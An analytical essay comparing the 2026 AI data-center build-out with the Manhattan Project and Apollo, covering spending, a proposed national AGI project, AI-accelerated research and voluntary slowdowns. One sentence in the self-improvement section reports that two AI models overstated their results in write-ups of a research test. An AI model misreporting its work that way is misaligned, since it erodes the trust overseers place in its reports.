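AI companies are in a hurry and are spending far more than usual. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but "that's not the world that we live in". The other marks of a crash program are harder to find.

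| Feature | Manhattan Project and Apollo | AI build-out in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of urgency | War, or a public deadline | Competition between companies |
| Goal | A bomb, or a Moon landing | AGI for some companies, cloud sales for others |
| Willingness to waste money | High | Moderate, since customers can use most of the hardware |
| Main customer | The government | Hundreds of millions of people and many companies |
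| Early evidence that the method would work | Partial for the bomb, strong for Apollo | Disputed |

The companies paying for most of the data centers rarely describe them as a route to AGI. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention "superintelligence" when they present their results, and the count for both Amazon and Google that quarter was zero. They talked about customer demand instead, with good reason. Google's cloud revenue had grown 63 percent in a year, and its customers had signed contracts for another $462 billion of services, Fortune (2026) reported in April. OpenAI and Anthropic do aim at AI that matches or exceeds human ability, but they have not agreed on a test that would show they had reached it, whereas everyone could see whether Apollo 11 had landed.

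A data center can still earn money if AGI never arrives, whereas the Manhattan Project's uranium plants would have been nearly worthless if the project had failed. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, agreed to rent one of its largest data centers to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. This makes the spending less of a gamble than a true crash program. The hardware doesn't keep its value for long, though, and Google expects its servers to last about six years.

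The AI build-out differs most from the Manhattan Project and Apollo in having weaker evidence that its method will work. Frisch and Peierls could estimate from physics roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and George Low's group at NASA could say that a Moon landing required no breakthrough. Nobody can calculate how much computation AGI needs. Davidson's two biological estimates differ by 17 powers of ten, and AGI may also depend on ideas nobody has had yet. AI systems have improved steadily as developers used more computation, which is good evidence that they will keep improving for a while, but not that the improvement will lead to AGI.

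The build-out as a whole is therefore better described as an investment boom that contains several crash programs. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, come fairly close to the definition, with an ambitious technical goal, intense urgency, and spending on computing that has roughly tripled in a year. A forecaster estimating how much effort is going into AGI should look mainly at what labs like these spend, and use the $740 billion to gauge how much hardware they could eventually rent.

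### Rival companies or one state project?

Several competing companies might reach a technical goal sooner than one government would. They do not depend on a legislature, and governments have often lost interest in expensive research. Congress never provided the money it had planned for fusion power, and the nuclear-powered aircraft program went through eight goals in nine years. AI companies can fund more research from sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Customers also tell a company quickly when its product doesn't work, and the designers of the nuclear-powered aircraft never got that kind of feedback.

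Competition also makes it unlikely that one bad decision will stop everyone. If a single agency had run AI research in 2015, it might have put most of its money into a method that failed. But this protection is weaker now, because all the leading laboratories train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. If that approach cannot produce AGI, they may all fail, as the COVID-19 vaccines could have.

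AI companies also keep their best methods secret from each other, so each has to rediscover what the others know, whereas the Manhattan Project's managers could combine their rival methods of separating uranium. The companies bid against each other for the same chips, while the wartime project could claim scarce materials ahead of other users. The price of renting chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late with computing capacity it had ordered.

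Revenue can also pull research toward whatever sells. If AGI depends mostly on problems that paying customers don't care about, such as learning continuously over many years, a company could grow quickly while making little progress on the hardest part. The managers of the nuclear-powered aircraft program made a similar mistake when they tested tires and electronics while the reactor fell behind. So far, though, the tasks that customers pay most for, especially programming, are also useful for AI research.

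On balance, the present AI build-out seems able to sustain its effort for longer than a state project, but less able to concentrate it on a single system. Its funding is less secure than the recent growth suggests, because investors can pull out faster than a government can cancel a program and might do so after a few bad quarters.

### What could a national project add?

Some American officials want the government to play a larger role. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed as its top recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Department of Energy has also repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

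Such proposals are usually vague, so Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, defined a specific one. In their version, the US government starts the project, pools private companies' computing power, and invests as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They estimate that it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which would be 500 times as large as the largest run at the time they wrote and about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

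Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from NASA's peak share of GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year in today's economy. They assume that the project spends this much for three years, that 80 percent goes on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. They also assume that the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

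The second method starts from chip sales. If Nvidia's sales to American customers kept growing on trend, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho calculate that running them all for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure lies between the results of the two methods.

The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, which is why the authors think a national project would be around two years ahead of schedule. They attribute about one of those years to putting the country's AI hardware under one organization, which would give the largest project four or five times as much. The rest seems to come mainly from using a larger share of that hardware for a single run.

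A shortage of electricity could have made this project impossible. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and a power plant of over 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho answer that companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027. The government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. This is plausible, but it is an inside view of a very large construction project, and Flyvbjerg's database gives plenty of reasons to expect delays.

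The authors are less confident about the steps that have to happen in order. Before a very large run, researchers train a series of smaller models to check that their methods still work at larger scales. Each test takes time, and researchers use its results to decide what to try next. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than the company had expected, perhaps partly for this reason. The final run is also a serial bottleneck. To finish by the end of December 2027, a 100-day run would have to start by late September, with nearly all of the chips already installed and working.

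A two-year lead in computation would also bring AGI forward by less than two years. If computation grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead means 16 times as much of it. But AI also improves through better methods. In the figures Alexander used to check Bio Anchors, methods and computation together raised effective compute by a factor of 10.7 a year, and at that rate a 16-fold increase takes about 14 months. A national project might also speed up progress on methods by pooling everyone's secrets, or slow it down with security rules and bureaucracy.

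Berg and Ho imagined a government project that would cost $244 billion a year. Companies have since spent much of that amount, and four of them are on course to spend about three times as much in 2026, though for many purposes and in many countries. A government that wanted to speed up AGI could therefore contribute more by combining what companies have already built than by providing money. But combining it would be much harder now that so many paying customers depend on that hardware.

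### AI that speeds up its own research

AI systems can help researchers build better AI systems, whereas uranium did not help physicists design the bomb. If each generation of AI shortens the time to the next, progress could speed up even without more money, a process AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. No past crash program offers a base rate for this, so a forecaster has to rely on AI companies' own measurements and a few outside tests.

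OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, has the most detailed figures. In October, the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or around $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users used $23,000 worth a day.

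A success rate of 46 percent doesn't mean that research goes 46 percent faster. Suppose tasks of this kind made up all of a researcher's work, and each success cost the researcher no time at all. The remaining 54 percent of the work would then take 54 percent of the time, so research would be 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9 times, as fast. Now suppose that half of every project is spent waiting for experiments to finish, which agents cannot shorten. The gain falls to

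1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54) ≈ 1.3 times.

The true gain could be even smaller, because researchers have to check the agents' work and probably give them the tasks the agents are most likely to complete. Agents can monitor a training run while the staff sleep, but this doesn't shorten a 100-day run.

Google DeepMind looked at the speed of its progress instead of the tasks its agents completed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model exceeded that trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power, staff and resources.

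Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight, because it rests on measurements and the company had little to gain from it. The two statements may also be compatible. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, as Davidson assumes, AI could be doing a growing share of the research while overall progress stays at its old pace. Google DeepMind has set thresholds for AI that automates or greatly accelerates research, and lists neither as reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by late 2027.

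Outside tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars of experiments, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Fable achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about AI's ability to invent one.

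*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from July. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors judged the results and rejected both. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and the newest models are better than the ones tested, but the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's figures. Agents do well on tasks where they can quickly check their own success, such as keeping a training run going normally. If most of the remaining difficulty is in having good ideas, speeding up everything else will shorten the schedule only a little.

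That could change quickly. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and AI has already solved mathematical problems that required new ideas. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the dates company leaders predict tend to be somewhat too early.

### How long can spending keep growing?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo ended when they reached their goals. The AI build-out has no goal that would end it in the same way, but it cannot keep growing at its current rate. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total, which roughly tripled in 2025. The leading laboratories can outgrow everyone else only until they are using most of the world's AI hardware. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would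 have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five.

After that, they could keep up the pace only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that, even with chips improving, fourfold growth would require annual spending to more than double each year. If spending only doubled each year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about half of the present US economy. This could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

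The build-out already shows signs of strain. The four largest spenders had $62 billion left over in the past year after paying for their investments, down 70 percent from the year before, and the latest quarter's figure was negative for three of them. They can borrow, and Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But companies that used to pay for data centers out of their profits now depend more on lenders, who may be less patient. TrendForce's forecast also implies that spending growth will slow from 106 percent in 2026 to 60 percent in 2027, although the increase in dollars would be larger in 2027.

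If spending on AI hardware stopped rising, the world's total computing power would keep growing, but more slowly each year. Suppose the total triples in one year, and spending then stays flat while each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. If no chips wear out, the total would grow by 87 percent in the next year, 60 percent in the year after that and 49 percent in the third. Davidson's model treats each 20 percent increase in computation as a trial, so fourfold growth gives between seven and eight trials a year, and growth of 49 percent gives about two. The yearly chance of AGI would fall accordingly, so forecasts based on growth in computation put an unusually large share of their probability in the next few years.

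### Companies that choose to slow down

Some AI company leaders also say they might deliberately slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

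The older programs offer only a partial precedent. NASA's James Webb declined to attempt a 1966 Moon landing because of the cost and risk, not because he thought reaching the Moon would be dangerous for the world. Fermi and Szilard delayed publishing their results in 1939 because they feared what others would do with them, but a French team published its own results anyway.

A short delay by one company probably makes little difference. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's six-week delay as postponing dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everyone else's work continue in the meantime. An agreement among all the leading companies, or a law, could have a much larger effect. Fitzgerald thinks the four big spenders will probably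 invest a trillion dollars in 2027 unless there is "some serious 'pacing'" of the market. AGI forecasts should include the same condition, but few do.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

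Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than their dates suggest. AI could match the best experts by 2030 and still take another decade to take over all the work that people do. Patel and Erdil disagree more clearly about the next three or four years. Patel expects AI to take over the hardest parts of AI research in that time, while Erdil thinks it probably won't. If Patel is right, the research would speed up before spending reaches its limits, and those limits would matter much less. Erdil's date of 2040 is about ten years after Epoch AI expects growth in computing power to have slowed, so most of the work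 leading up to 2040 would have to happen at a more ordinary pace.
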